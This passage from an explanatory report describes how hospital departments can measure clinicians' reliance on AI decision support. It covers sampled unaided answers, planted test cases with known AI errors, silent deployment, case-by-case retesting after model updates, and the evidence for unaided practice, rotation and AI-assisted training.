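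To calculate RAIR and RSR, a department needs to record people's answers before they see the AI's. To limit the extra time this takes, it can set the software to require a first answer on only a random sample of cases, perhaps one in ten. Someone who has seen neither answer then determines the correct answer for each case.

With yes-or-no questions, the reviewer can save time by concentrating on cases where the first answer and the AI's differed, since exactly one of them must be right. In the example, that means reviewing 230 cases instead of 1,000. The department should still check some of the 770 agreements, because in ten of them the clinician and the AI were both wrong.

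RSR is hard to measure when the AI is good, because a sample of 200 ordinary cases would contain only about eight in which the AI was wrong and the clinician right. A department can collect more of these by using *planted test cases*. It adds old cases with known answers to the worklist, including some that the AI got wrong, and tells the clinician the right answer straight afterwards. No patient is waiting for the result. Mistakes the AI really made are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. Planted errors should also be rare, or staff will become more alert than they are in ordinary work.

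The results are better for judging a department than a person. If one radiologist catches 15 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

A law firm can plant a misdescribed judgment in a training exercise, but should never plant one in a live file, where it could end up in a brief.

None of these measures directly shows whether people are losing their skills. To measure this, the department has to switch the AI off for some cases and track unaided accuracy over time. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately. The software can still record the answer it would have given, which Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment, so the department also learns how the AI would have done on those cases.

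These cases should be chosen at random. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that clinicians probably get more AI support on harder cases. Heavy users could therefore look less skilled simply because their cases were harder.

Small samples will miss even a serious decline. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%. A large department might reach that number in a year, but no hospital could reach it for each endoscopist.

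### Retesting after a model update

An update can make an AI more accurate overall but more dangerous to rely on for a while. Suppose a new version is right in 960 of a department's 1,000 stored test cases, up from 950. It might have corrected 30 old errors and introduced 20 new ones. Staff who had learned to distrust the old version on blurred scans may now reject good advice about them, and miss new errors on scans where they had always trusted the AI.

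The department should therefore compare the two versions case by case before switching to the new one, and show staff the cases that only the new version gets wrong. These also make good planted cases. The department also has to restart its audit of RAIR and RSR, because the earlier figures measure how people handled a different set of errors. If the vendor updates the tool every month, a department may never collect enough cases on one version for an audit. It could ask the vendor for fewer updates, or rely mainly on planted cases, which produce results sooner.

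### Unaided practice, training and rotation

A hospital should decide whether it still needs a skill before paying to preserve it. If clinicians can't improve on an AI's answers for some task, their unaided skill matters mainly when the system is down or the patient population changes. If they do catch the AI's errors, losing the skill would make everyday decisions less accurate.

**Unaided practice** has a sound rationale but little direct evidence in medicine or law. The best support comes from the pilots Cline mentions, and the American aviation regulator has encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly manually. Practising without AI can also harm patients if the AI improves care. Budzyń and colleagues cite pooled trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points, so 100 practice colonoscopies without it could leave about eight patients with an undetected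 adenoma. Studies of everyday use have often found no such benefit, which would make unaided practice less harmful. Radiologists and lawyers can avoid this risk by practising on old scans and closed cases.

**Rotation** between work with and without AI has mixed support. The Japanese endoscopists worked in rooms with and without AI and kept their skills. But the Polish endoscopists also did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, so if their decline was real, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. Neither study compared rotation with using AI all the time.

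**Training with AI** has better evidence, at least for beginners. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* found that trainees who learned robotic suturing by following an AI's guide to an expert's movements still did better than others when the guide was off. But suturing along a visible path is a very different skill from judging a diagnosis. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* reports a randomised trial of 45 first-year residents. Those who used ChatGPT and met a senior doctor each week to correct its answers did better than those who used only ChatGPT or only textbooks and websites. No group had the senior doctor without ChatGPT, so the teacher may account for most of the improvement.

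Training people to spot AI errors looks less promising. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop after which 79.5% of residents felt confident judging AI output, up from 60.4%, but it didn't test whether their judgment had improved. Even the much longer course in Qazi and colleagues' trial didn't stop physicians from accepting serious errors. A hospital that runs such a course should give staff planted cases before and after, since a course that raises only their confidence could make them easier to mislead.
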